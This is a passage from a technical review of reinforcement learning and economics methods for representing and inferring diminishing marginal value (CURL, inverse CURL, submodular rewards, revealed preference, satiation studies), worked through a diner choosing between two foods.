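| 5 | 7, 3 | 0.57 | 0.58 | All B |

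After eight policies, the averages are 6.875 and 3.125, and they keep approaching the optimum. Zahavy and colleagues show that with suitable algorithms on both sides, the shortfall after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K.

This four-step loop is an old optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe. Zahavy and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's widest-margin algorithm for matching feature counts is a variant of it that minimises the distance between the learner's counts and the expert's. Although Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward was linear, their learner has a non-linear objective, and its reward changes from round to round.

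Solving a new problem from scratch in every round is slow. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) instead improve a single policy in small steps. At each step, their method estimates the policy's occupancy measure, computes the gradient of F there, treats that gradient as a temporary reward and adjusts the policy to earn more of it. The method also adds a bonus for rarely visited parts of the environment so that it doesn't undervalue them. According to Lin and colleagues, most earlier theory either applied only to environments small enough to list every state or relied on assumptions that removed the need to explore. Their guarantees cover large environments whose transition probabilities can be described compactly using known features.

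To come within ε of the optimum, the method needs a number of runs that grows as 1/ε⁴ if it collects fresh data for every step, and as 1/ε² if it reuses old data. Halving the permitted error requires about sixteen times as many runs in the first case and four times as many in the second. The 1/ε² rate matches that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it holds only up to an extra error that depends on how flexible the policies are.

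But these guarantees don't cover the diner's score, which takes the square root of a total over all ten days. Lin and colleagues assume that F adds up a separate concave function for each time step. Such an objective can favour varying the day-four dish across many repeated runs, but it can't make A worth less on day four if the diner had A on day three.

### Inferring a concave utility from behaviour

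Inverse CURL starts from behaviour that maximises a concave objective and tries to infer the reward behind it. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe their paper, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, as the first formal treatment of this problem. They were motivated mainly by people's limited attention, which concave objectives can also represent.

In their example, a captain can sail to three ports worth 10, 5 and 1, and entering shark-infested waters costs 100. The sea is fully predictable, so a captain who steered perfectly would go to the best port. This captain is mentally overloaded and knows that mistakes are likely. Çelikok and colleagues represent the cost of careful steering with the objective

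r·d − λ KL(d, d₀),

where d₀ is the occupancy measure of a low-effort habit, KL measures how far the captain's behaviour departs from that habit, and λ is the price of departing from it. The captain heads for the second-best port by a route that leaves room for error.

In standard IRL, a reward is feasible if no change of action in any state would improve on the demonstrator's policy. The captain's true reward fails this test because it makes the trip to the best port strictly better. Unlimited demonstrations wouldn't help, since they would only confirm that the captain goes to the second-best port. The frozen gradient of the captain's whole objective is feasible, but it combines the worth of the ports with the effort of steering. An autopilot trained on it might sail to the second-best port even though it could reach the best one safely.

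Çelikok and colleagues define a better feasible set using a theorem by Geist and colleagues, who proved that every CURL problem is equivalent to a mean-field game. In a mean-field game, each member of a huge population receives a reward that depends on the population's average behaviour, which no single member can shift. In the diner example, the population is a city of identical diners, and the reward is 3/(2√a) for A and 1/√b for B, where a and b are the city's average counts. If the city averages five and five, A gives a higher reward and everyone wants to switch to it. At 6.92 and 3.08, both foods give a reward of 0.57 and nobody gains by switching, so the city is in equilibrium. The population is a mathematical device, and its average represents the diner's own average behaviour.

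The amount that one member could gain by switching is the exploitability of the behaviour. If d_E is the observed occupancy measure and r_E is the reward at that average,

exploitability = max_d (r_E·d) − r_E·d_E.

Under the diner's true function, exploitability is 1.12 at five and five, 0.07 at seven and three, and 0 at 6.92 and 3.08. Çelikok and colleagues define the feasible set as all rewards that give the observed behaviour zero exploitability, where a reward now depends on the average behaviour as well as the state and action. They prove that behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if its exploitability is zero. Applied strictly, this condition would reject the true function for a diner who eats seven and three, because whole meals don't allow the ideal split. In practice, an observer would have to accept a small positive exploitability.

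The new set admits too many functions, whereas the old one admitted too few, because the new condition depends only on marginal values at the observed average. For a diner who averages 6.92 As and 3.08 Bs, it accepts 3√a + 2√b, but also 9 ln a + 4 ln b and complete indifference, since all three give A and B equal marginal value at that point. The three differ away from that point, for example in how much the diner would lose by eating ten Bs.

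Choosing a family of functions in advance narrows the set of possible rewards. Suppose an observer assumes θ√a + 2√b and must find θ. The observed average has an exploitability of 1.32 when θ is 2, 0 when it is 3, and 0.58 when it is 4, so only the true value fits. But an observer who assumed θ ln a + 4 ln b would get an equally perfect fit with θ = 9. Computing each exploitability requires solving one ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the reward frozen at the observed average, and evaluating the demonstrator under that same reward. Çelikok and colleagues show that if exploitability is a convex function of the parameters and the rewards are smooth enough, an existing algorithm can bring it below ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε².

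Çelikok and colleagues assume known transition probabilities and leave experiments to future research. They show that an estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour improves with more data, but they can't bound how far the resulting set of rewards is from the correct one after any finite number of demonstrations.

### Average behaviour and single runs

A CURL objective scores the expected occupancy measure rather than scoring each run and averaging the results. The single coin toss between ten As and ten Bs has expected counts of seven and three, so CURL gives it a score of 11.40, although its average run is worth only 8.54 to the diner.

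The gap always goes in this direction. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function F and a random occupancy measure d,

F(E[d]) ≥ E[F(d)].

The left side is the CURL objective, and the right side is the average value of the diner's individual runs. The two are equal when the function is linear, so the distinction doesn't matter in ordinary reinforcement learning.

CURL therefore doesn't solve the problem that feature counts had with the coin toss, and its algorithms can even produce coin-toss behaviour. In the table of successive policies, every policy after the first served a single food, and only their average was balanced. If a system picks one of these policies at random and follows it, the diner almost always gets ten identical meals. Lin and colleagues' guarantee also applies to a mixture that picks one of the learned policies at random. One can convert an average occupancy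 measure into a single policy by recording how often each action follows each state, but for a list of all-A and all-B runs, the resulting policy chooses the first dish at random and then keeps ordering it.

Which side of the inequality to use depends on who receives the benefits. A food bank that pools deliveries from many vans cares about the average delivery, because one van's surplus of rice makes up for another's surplus of beans. The diner can't pool runs this way, because ten meals of B are just as monotonous even if the coin could have landed the other way.

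Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many applications resemble the diner more than the food bank. An investor lives through one market history, and engineers often judge a robot on a single deployment. Mutti and colleagues therefore study the expected value of F when d is the average over n actual runs. For the coin-tossing diner, this value is 8.54 with one run, 9.91 with two and 11.22 with ten, and it approaches 11.40 as n grows.

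They also bound the loss from optimising for infinitely many runs when only n will take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n),

where T is the length of a run, S is the number of states and L limits how steeply F can change. Four times as many runs halve the bound. A bound of this kind shows only how large the loss could be, so Mutti and colleagues also computed the best policies for three tiny problems and simulated each of them 1,000 times.

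One of these closely resembles the diner's problem. In runs of twelve steps, the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The policy optimised for single runs matched these shares every time, while the policy optimised for the average missed them in some runs. The other two problems, on exploration and financial risk, gave similar results. The environments were deliberately as simple as possible, so the results show that the loss can occur, but not how large it usually is.

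Optimising for single runs is harder because the best policy may have to remember what has happened so far. Mutti and colleagues' exact method adds the whole history to the state and gives F as the reward at the end of the run, which makes the reward linear again, in features of the history. A concave score for average behaviour can't always be converted this way because it can violate the independence axiom, as the smaller of two expected counts can.

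### Submodular rewards

Submodular reinforcement learning scores each run separately but doesn't treat it as an arbitrary history. Prajapat and colleagues assign a value G to the set of states that the agent visits, with the time of each visit attached. G is submodular if, whenever a set X is contained in a larger set Y and v is in neither,

G(X ∪ {v}) − G(X) ≥ G(Y ∪ {v}) − G(Y).

A new visit therefore adds at least as much to a short list of visits as to a longer list that includes it.

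Their item-collection task has the value

Σ min(count, cap),

summed over groups of items. With a cap of two red items and one blue, collecting red, red, red, blue adds 1, 1, 0 and 1. The diner's function is also submodular. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, a survey, give the general rule. Applying a non-decreasing concave function, such as a square root or a cap, to a count produces a submodular function, and adding such functions together preserves the property.

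Because each visit has a time attached, submodular rewards can also represent satiation that wears off. In Liu and colleagues' model, every pair of meals of the same food lowers the total by λγ^k, where k is the number of days between them. The sequence AABB scores lower than ABAB because its repeated meals are one day apart instead of two. An extra meal brings a deduction for every other meal of the same food, so its marginal value falls as more of those meals are added.

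A bonus for change isn't submodular when written directly. Meal B on day two earns nothing by itself but earns the bonus if meal A was eaten on day one, so adding meal B is worth more when the set already contains meal A. But with exactly one meal every day, a penalty for repeats ranks complete runs in the same order as a bonus for changes, and the penalty is submodular. The framework still doesn't cover goods that are useful only together, such as a left boot and a right boot.

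Submodular problems also differ from CURL in the policies they require. Prajapat and colleagues prove that among policies that depend only on the current state and time, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. If the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, policies that also use the past do no better. The diner with a reliable kitchen can therefore follow a timetable, but if the kitchen sometimes runs out of A, the diner may do better by keeping track of what has arrived.

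Finding a good policy can still be very hard. Prajapat and colleagues prove that even in deterministic environments, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible value in every problem, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The proof uses the orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited number of steps chooses a walk to maximise a submodular score. A low-scoring street may be the only way to a high-scoring district, and an algorithm may have to examine a huge number of walks to find it. By contrast, the diner's problem is easy because the diner can order either food on any day. Ordering whichever food adds more that day leads to seven and three. In Liu and colleagues' example with unequal foods, the same greedy rule fell short of the best total by about 3%.

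Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SubPO, extends this greedy idea to environments where the agent has to travel. It runs the current policy, records how much each step increased G, and makes an action more likely if the steps that followed it brought large increases. In symbols, the direction of improvement is

E[ Σ_i ∇ log π(a_i | s_i) ( Σ_{j≥i} gain_j − baseline_i ) ],

where gain_j is the increase in G at step j. The baseline is an estimate based on the run so far, which reduces noise without changing the average. In the run of red, red, red, blue, choosing the third red is followed by gains of 0 and 1, and choosing the blue by a gain of 1.

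These gains are the same history-dependent rewards that Bowling and colleagues derived from a utility function. But SubPO uses the history only to compute the training signal, so the policy can depend on the current state alone. This avoids the huge state space but may miss a better policy that uses memory. The formula is correct for any function of the set of visits, submodular or not.

SubPO's guarantees depend on submodularity. In nearly deterministic environments where the agent can reach any state from any other in one step, SubPO can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. In general environments, it can achieve a constant fraction of the best value if G has limited curvature. To define curvature, Dutta and colleagues compare what each element adds when everything else is already in the set with what it adds when the set is empty. Curvature is 1 minus the smallest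 ratio of the first amount to the second. It is 0 for a linear reward and 1 for a hard cap. For the diner, with ten possible meals of each food, it is 0.84.

Prajapat and colleagues applied SubPO to a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where neighbouring areas give overlapping information. They also applied it to tasks including experiment design, exploring a building, car racing and controlling simulated robots. They report that it learned effective strategies from relatively little data and scaled to large state spaces. These results are evidence that systems can optimise rewards with diminishing returns in practice, although the designers supplied those rewards.

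In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph*, Anand, Banerjee and Ali (2025) try to reduce the computation such training needs by discarding redundant states from each run before updating the policy. A state v is a candidate for removal if it adds little once another state u is in the set, and u adds something that no other state can replace. Each round of pruning keeps a small random sample and drops about 65% of the remaining states, starting with the most redundant. They report higher rewards than existing methods on a benchmark from earlier work. They chose the pruning settings based on performance in preliminary experiments, so it isn't clear how well the same settings would work elsewhere.

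### A utility over total reward

In all these submodular problems, the algorithm can find out the value of any run. An observer of someone else's behaviour has to infer the non-linear function as well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, address a version of this in which the function applies to a single total. They assume that a person maximises

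E[ U(Σ r_t) ],

where the rewards r_t are known and U is an unknown increasing function. If U is concave, extra reward matters less to someone who already has a lot, and the person avoids risk.

Such a person may act differently in the same situation depending on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. A policy that depends only on the current options can't match both choices.

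The model captures attitudes to risk but not the diner's wish for a balance of foods. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the environment is deterministic, U has no effect on the best behaviour, because a larger total is always better. If A has the higher weight and the kitchen is reliable, ten meals of A is the best choice under every increasing U. U would have some effect if the kitchen were unreliable, but a single total still wouldn't record which food it came from. Representing the wish for balance would require a separate curve for each food.

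Even a single curve is hard to identify. Suppose the possible totals run from 0 to 2, with U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2 to fix the scale. If someone prefers a certain total of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, U(1) must be at least 1, and it must be below 2 because U is increasing. That range covers everything from indifference to risk to extreme aversion to it. If the same person accepts the gamble when the chance of winning rises to 70%, U(1) can be at most 1.4. Each gamble at different odds narrows the range further.

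Lazzati and Metelli show that this ambiguity matters because two utilities that fit the same behaviour in one environment can lead to entirely different policies once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. A policy that is nearly optimal under one can be much worse under the other. They also prove that an observer could identify U exactly from the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. No observer will have that much data, but the result indicates that observing behaviour in varied environments is more useful than observing it repeatedly in the same one.

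The researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at various points in a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards, given various amounts already earned. Ten made choices that depended on past earnings, which supports the claim that people's behaviour can depend on accumulated reward even in a small problem. But the participants were colleagues answering hypothetical questions, and the questions drew attention to the amount earned. A dependence on past earnings also doesn't by itself establish that people maximise the expected value of some U.

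When Lazzati and Metelli fitted utilities to these answers, their algorithm converged fastest with very large steps. They think this is partly because many utilities fit one person's choices in one environment, so a compatible one is easy to find. In simulations with several environments, the best step size was sometimes much smaller, as they would expect if fewer utilities fit.

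## What choices can reveal about satiation

People switch between options for many reasons, and most of these look the same to an observer. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, gives the example of someone who drank Coke on Monday and Tuesday, then a different soft drink each day through Saturday. She chose Dr. Pepper on Wednesday because it was cheap, another drink on Friday because Coke wasn't available, and club soda on Saturday to mix with Scotch. Only Thursday's 7-Up was for a change of pace. An observer with just the list of drinks would count four switches and couldn't tell which one was the change of pace.

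The diner's seven meals of A and three of B have at least five possible explanations. The diner may tire of A, choose with some randomness, have no preference between them, enjoy change for its own sake, or not yet know which food is better. In experiments that McAlister cites, people who chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products first explored them systematically and later alternated among a few favourites. Early variety of this kind is a way of gathering information, so it should fade once the diner knows the menu, while variety caused by satiation should persist.

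### What seven and three imply

Suppose that the value of each food depends only on how many meals of it the diner eats. Let v_A(n) and v_B(n) be the values that the n-th meals of A and B add. If seven meals of A and three of B are at least as good as six and four, then v_A(7) ≥ v_B(4). If they are at least as good as eight and two, then v_B(3) ≥ v_A(8). Comparisons with the other eight splits give similar conditions on larger swaps, which follow from these two if marginal values never rise.

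The square roots satisfy both conditions (0.59 against 0.54, and 0.64 against 0.55), but so do equal fixed weights. A diner who cares only about the prizes on two loyalty cards, one for the seventh meal of A and one for the third meal of B, also satisfies them. The first six meals of A are worth nothing to that diner, and the seventh is worth a lot.

If the diner strictly prefers seven and three to both neighbouring splits, the observer can say a little more. Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

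[v_A(7) − v_A(8)] + [v_B(3) − v_B(4)] > 0,

so the marginal value of at least one food must fall at that point. But the order itself doesn't show whether the preference is strict.

A restaurant could test for satiation by offering a diner fewer meals in a mixed order: ten meals of A, ten of B, or four of each. If the diner values these orders at 9.49, 6.32 and 10, they will give up two meals to get the mixture. No positive fixed weights w_A and w_B per meal can explain this choice, because the mixture would have to be worth at least 10w_A and at least 10w_B. Adding these conditions gives 8(w_A + w_B) ≥ 10(w_A + w_B), which is impossible for positive weights. A noisy chooser with fixed weights might occasionally take the mixture, but not most of the time.

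### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat published a general result in 1967 about what choices from several budgets can show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) treats it as a method of IRL. For each observation k, the observer knows the prices p_k and the bundle x_k that the consumer bought. The budget is linear, so each good has a fixed price per unit.

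If the consumer bought one bundle when another was affordable, the first must be at least as good. If the other would have left money over, the first must be better, because the consumer could have spent the change on something. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of such comparisons that leads back to its starting point with a strict step along the way. Afriat proved that for any finite set of choices from linear budgets, the following are equivalent:

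1. Some increasing utility function explains every choice.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x_s − x_k) for every pair of observations.
4. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains every choice.

The number φ_k is the utility of bundle k, and λ_k is the value of an extra unit of money when the consumer bought it. A computer can search for these numbers with a linear program. The concave utility is then

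U(x) = min over k of { φ_k + λ_k p_k·(x − x_k) },

the lower envelope of one flat surface per observation.

For example, suppose the diner has 10 to spend in each of two weeks. In the first week every meal costs 1, and the diner buys seven of A and three of B. In the second week A costs 2 and B still costs 1, and the best affordable order under 3√a + 2√b is three of A and four of B. The first order was too expensive in the second week, so there is no cycle and GARP holds. Without noise, fixed weights can't explain both orders, because the first requires equal weights and the second requires A's weight to be twice B's.

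Setting φ to 10 and 7, and both λs to 1, satisfies the inequalities and gives

U = min{ a + b, 2a + b − 3 }.

Under this function, each of the first three meals of A is worth 2, each later one is worth 1, and every meal of B is worth 1. The two orders are therefore as consistent with a diner who never tires of B as they are with the square roots.

A concave utility can fit a consumer's choices even if the consumer's own marginal values don't fall. For example, a diner might value a meals of one food and b meals of another at a² + b², so that each meal of a food makes the next one more valuable. With linear prices, this diner always spends everything on the cheaper food, which the function a + b also explains. Krishnamurthy concludes more generally that no finite number of observations from linear budgets can detect a violation of concavity. The survey *New developments in revealed preference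 theory* (2019) likewise notes that maximising a concave utility has the same empirical content as maximising a "locally non-satiated" one, for which some better bundle always exists nearby.

The theorem also does not measure how fast marginal value falls. Choices without risk depend only on the ranking of bundles, which any increasing transformation of the utility function preserves. With three meals of B, the diner's seventh A adds 0.59 and the eighth adds 0.55. If the whole utility function is cubed, the seventh adds 218 and the eighth 224. Marginal value now rises, yet the diner makes the same choices from every budget. Choices between gambles could distinguish the two scales, subject to the identification problems that arise with utilities over returns.

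(The theorem also assumes that more is better. A diner who leaves money unspent because ten meals are too many falls outside it, and without such an assumption a constant utility could explain any behaviour at all.)

The guarantee weakens with infinitely many observations. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) refers to known examples of infinite datasets that a quasiconcave utility, one with a taste for mixtures, generates but no concave utility explains. Philip Reny proved in 2015 that GARP still guarantees a quasiconcave utility.

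### Curved budgets and dated meals

Choices can provide evidence about a taste for mixtures, because rescaling the utility function doesn't change that taste. Economists call preferences convex if someone who is indifferent between two bundles likes any blend of them at least as well. The cubed function still represents convex preferences, although its marginal values rise.

Straight budgets can't reveal a violation. A consumer who dislikes mixtures never buys them, so the observer doesn't learn how bad they are. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, show that some curved budgets can reveal a violation, and develop a test for any collection of budgets. Two menus illustrate the idea. Say a kitchen that discounts mixed orders offers either one of A and nine of B, or six of each. On another day, it offers either nine of A and one of B, or six of each. Suppose the diner turns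 down six of each both times.

Averaging the two chosen orders gives five of each. If preferences are convex, five of each must be at least as good as the worse of the two orders. Six of each is better still, so the diner should have taken it at least once. No increasing utility with convex preferences can therefore explain both choices. They are consistent with the utility a² + b², which gives each lopsided order 82 and six of each 72.

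Whether choices can test for convex preferences depends on which way the edge of the budget curves. Quah and Tang prove that assuming convexity adds nothing testable if the bundles outside each budget form a convex set. Bulk discounts on each food create budgets of this kind because they make large orders of one food cheap compared with mixtures. Discounts for mixed orders can make the edge curve the other way.

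Even a well-designed menu reveals a taste for mixtures only among the goods as the observer defines them, so detecting satiation requires the observer to distinguish goods by date. Suppose the diner has 9 to spend each day. On Monday A costs 9 and B costs 8, and the diner orders A. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the diner orders B. If the observer treats these as two choices by someone with the same tastes, each food is revealed to be better than the other, which violates GARP and makes satiation look like inconsistency. If the observer treats Monday's A and Tuesday's A as different goods, the contradiction disappears, but the data then contain only one observation, a two-day plan, which cannot violate GARP on its own.

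To learn more from choices, the observer has to assume something about how appetite changes. If satiation wears off completely within a week, the observer can test plans for separate weeks against each other. A rule for how satiation fades would also make single days comparable.

### Estimates from diaries and time use

McAlister's model provides such a rule. It describes each soft drink by its attributes, such as sweetness and carbonation, and gives the drinker an inventory of each attribute, which grows with every drink and shrinks over time. The preference for drink k is

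−Σ_j w_j (I_j + x_kj − x*_j)²,

where I_j is the current inventory of attribute j, x_kj is the amount in the drink, x*_j is the ideal inventory and w_j is the attribute's importance. The drinker therefore wants whatever brings the inventories closest to their ideal levels.

In McAlister's illustration, a Coke contains 9 units of caffeine and a Dr. Pepper 7, and half of the caffeine inventory remains from one day to the next. After two days of Coke and one of Dr. Pepper, the inventory is 13.75, which falls to 6.88 by the following day. If the ideal is 10 and only caffeine matters, Coke comes closest to the ideal on the first day. On the fourth day, a caffeine-free drink comes closest because it leaves the inventory at 6.88, whereas Coke would raise it to 15.88.

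An analyst who ignored the inventory would conclude on the fourth day that the drinker's ideal was only 3.12 units of caffeine. McAlister proves that the error in the ideal point always equals the inventory, while the importance weights are unaffected. A survey on another day would produce a different ideal point, even though the drinker's tastes had not changed.

McAlister tested the model on 36 business students in Seattle in late 1978. Twice a week, they reported every soft drink they had consumed and ranked ten brands by how much they wanted each one at that moment. She fitted the model to the first 50 days and used it to predict choices in the last 30. It reproduced the rankings better than two models that ignored past consumption, and predicted more of the actual choices.

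This is reasonable evidence that recent consumption matters, but weaker evidence for this particular account of how. The rival models made the same predictions every day, so any model that accounted for past consumption might have beaten them, including one based on a taste for change. McAlister also set the share of inventory that remains each day to one half for every student and attribute, because her estimation method needed a value in advance. Sarigöllü (1998), in *Satiation and switching*, later estimated this share for the first time, using a method designed for purchase records and tested on simulated data.

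Chandra Bhat's multiple discrete-continuous model addresses a different problem, how people divide a budget among several goods at once. In the version from his 2008 paper on the role of its utility parameters, utility is

U(x) = Σ_k (γ_k/α_k) ψ_k [ (x_k/γ_k + 1)^(α_k) − 1 ],

where x_k is the amount of good k. Its marginal value is

ψ_k (x_k/γ_k + 1)^(α_k − 1).

The first tiny amount is therefore worth ψ_k per unit. If α_k is 1, marginal value stays at ψ_k, as under a linear reward. If α_k is lower, marginal value falls as the amount grows, and falls faster when γ_k is small. Because of the "+ 1", a person's best choice can include none of a good. Under 3√a + 2√b, the best choice always includes some of each food when meals are divisible, because the marginal value of each food is infinite at zero.

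The two satiation parameters have similar effects. With ψ = 3, setting α = 0 (which makes the formula a logarithm) and γ = 4 gives a marginal value of 2.40 after one unit and 2.00 after two. Setting α = 0.5 and γ = 1.78 gives 2.40 and 2.06. These curves are hard to distinguish using choices over small amounts, so researchers usually fix one parameter and estimate the other.

Even then, a single split is weak evidence of curvature. If we drop γ, the diner's utility could have the form ψ_A a^α/α + ψ_B b^α/α. With the right weights, any α below 1 fits the ideal split of 6.92 and 3.08, but different values of α predict different purchases when a price changes. The table shows how many meals of A the diner would buy under each candidate utility.

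| α | ψ_A/ψ_B that fits the first split | Meals of A at price 1 | Meals of A at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 6.92 | 2.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 6.92 | 0.02 |

Bhat first applied his model, in a slightly different form, to how San Francisco Bay Area residents divided their weekend leisure time (*A multiple discrete–continuous extreme value model*, 2005). The estimated satiation parameter for every activity was significantly below 1, so he rejected constant marginal value. But an hour of any activity always uses one hour of leisure time, so this dataset lacks the price changes that separate the rows above. The estimates must rely more on differences between people and on the assumed formula. They also describe how marginal value falls as people spend more time on an activity, but not how it recovers.

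### Past choices and stable differences between people

Pooling many people gives more data but creates another ambiguity. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman considered why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Being unemployed may change their prospects, which he called state dependence. Or some people may have faced a higher risk all along, so their past unemployment reflects that risk but doesn't add to it.

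Satiation makes people less likely to repeat a choice, but differences in preference between people can make repetition more common in pooled records. Suppose half of a town's diners prefer A. They order A with probability 0.8 after a meal of A, and always order A after a meal of B. The other half behave the same way with the foods reversed. Every diner is less likely to order a food just after eating it. Yet in the pooled records, a diner who ate A yesterday orders it today with probability 0.67, and one who ate B yesterday orders A with probability 0.33. The diners appear to have formed habits because most of those who ate A yesterday prefer A.

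Following the same people for longer lets researchers account for each person's own preferences before looking for an effect of past choices. Models of brand choice do this in several ways. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* lets variety seeking differ between people and between purchases. It includes a model without memory as a special case, so researchers can check whether memory improves the fit. *Variety seeking, purchase timing, and the ‘lightning bolt’ brand choice model* combines stable differences between people, habit and attribute satiation, and links brand choice to the time since the last purchase.

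The time between purchases is useful evidence because satiation should fade during a long gap, while a stable preference should not. But shoppers choose when to buy, and someone who waits a month may have been ill or on holiday and may want something different for that reason.

### Variety chosen in advance

Some of the variety in people's choices comes from the way they choose. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, had students choose among six snacks for three class meetings a week apart. Some picked one snack at each meeting, and others picked all three at the first meeting, to eat one per week. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose week by week.

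Satiation that lasted a week could not explain the difference, since both groups ate on the same schedule. It would also have to fade very slowly. Even if half of it carried over each day, less than 1% would remain after a week.

The students who planned ahead may not have known what they would want in two weeks, which partly justifies choosing a variety of snacks. Variety makes three disappointing weeks less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected value of the snacks if the student can't swap them between weeks. If one snack is worth 3 on average in any week and another is worth 2, three of the first are worth 9 on average, and replacing one of them with the second lowers the total to 8.

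Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, ran a similar comparison with children on Halloween. Some children chose one chocolate bar at each of two neighbouring houses, which offered the same two kinds. Others chose two bars at a single house. All the children who chose both bars at once took one of each kind, compared with 48% of those who chose at separate houses. The chocolate went into the same bag either way, so the difference is unlikely to come from when the children planned to eat it.

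Read and Loewenstein propose that people who choose several items together treat them as a set and underestimate how much time will pass between consuming them. An observer who fitted a satiation model to Simonson's advance choices might therefore infer that appetite takes weeks to recover. The week-by-week choices would suggest much less satiation. For the diner, it matters whether the seven and three came from one ten-day plan or from ten separate orders.

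### Pre-feeding and other tests

Experimenters can avoid some of this ambiguity by creating satiation themselves. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, an animal learns to work for a food, and the experimenter then makes that food less valuable. *The role of incentive learning in instrumental outcome revaluation by sensory-specific satiety* (Balleine and Dickinson, 1998) reports using specific satiety to do this. Rats learned two actions that earned different foods, ate one of the foods freely, and then chose between the actions. They favoured the action that had earned the other food.

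Such tests normally deliver no food during the choice, so the rat can't discover by eating the food that it has become less appealing. It must rely on its current appetite and what it already knows about each action. In the labyrinth, a comparable test would give mice water before they entered, which would help separate the effect of reduced thirst from that of the port's 90-second delay.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found that rats with extensive training kept pressing a lever even after he made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Their behaviour had become a habit, so it no longer depended on the food's value. A diner who orders A every Friday out of habit could also be tired of it.

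Pre-feeding also shows only that satiation can change choices, not that it caused a particular switch. Combining several tests can narrow down the causes. The table shows the results expected under each explanation if no other cause is at work.

| Test | Satiation | Noise | Indifference | Uncertainty about taste | Wish for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the budget: four of each food, or ten of one | Often takes the mixture | Usually takes ten of the preferred food | Takes ten of either | Takes the mixture only while still learning | Often takes the mixture |
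| Impose a week's delay between meals | Repeats the favourite more | No change | No consistent change | No change, unless memory fades | No change, if the last meal still counts |
| Pre-feed A | Avoids A, then returns to it | No change | No consistent change | Lasting change, up or down, as the diner learns about A | Avoids A at the next choice |
| Reorder the options on the menu | No change | No change, if errors ignore position | May follow position | May follow position at first | No change |

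Combining pre-feeding with a delay is especially useful for separating satiation from a wish for change, and varying the portion size also helps. If satiation drives the choice, a full plate of A should make the diner less likely to order A next than one bite would, whereas a diner who wants a change may need only a bite of A for B to feel like one. If the choices vary only because of noise, the probability of ordering A should stay at 0.7 after either portion.

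### What economists can now identify

Suppose the observer has enough data to know how often the diner orders each food after every relevant history. The rewards still don't follow from these frequencies alone. Rawat and Rust show that under the softmax model, with the noise scale set to 1,

log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where π is the probability of an action and Q is its value, including its effect on the future. Frequencies therefore reveal differences in Q, not the immediate rewards.

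This is a particular problem for satiation, because eating A today makes A less appealing tomorrow. In the earlier four-day example, A was worth slightly more than B on the third day, but the patient diner chose B to let the appetite for A recover. An observer who ignored this planning would conclude that A was worth less than B that day, and would overestimate satiation.

One solution is to assume the reward for some action is known in every state. If the observer also knows the discount factor and how the state changes, they can work out all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serialised fiction. Readers could always stop, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. For the diner, the equivalent action might be skipping a meal.

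The assumption is risky because a wrong value can still fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose skipping a meal is unpleasant when the diner is hungry and painless after a large lunch. An observer who sets the value of skipping to zero in both cases will count relief from hunger as part of the value of food, so the inferred value of every food will fall after lunch. That drop may help predict whether the diner eats, but it isn't evidence that the diner has lost appetite for A in particular.

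Another solution is to observe the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For example, if a restaurant announces that it will close tomorrow, the diner no longer has a reason to save an appetite for its version of A, so today's order is better evidence of today's reward.

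Some predictions don't require a unique reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showing that certain important counterfactuals are the same under every reward that fits the data. Other predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to check, usually that people correctly anticipate how their actions change the future. The choices of Simonson's students cast doubt on this assumption for satiation, because if the students had accurately forecast their own appetites, their advance choices should have been closer to what they would choose each week. According to Rawat and Rust, there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

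## Whether constant marginal value leads to harmful extremes

Ten meals of A would disappoint the diner but harm nobody. The same kind of reward is more worrying in a far more capable system. With fixed weights of 3 on A and 2 on B, a system that maximises the total will give up even the last B for anything more than two thirds of an A. If A were factory output and B were clean rivers, the system would trade away the last clean river for the same amount of factory output as the first.

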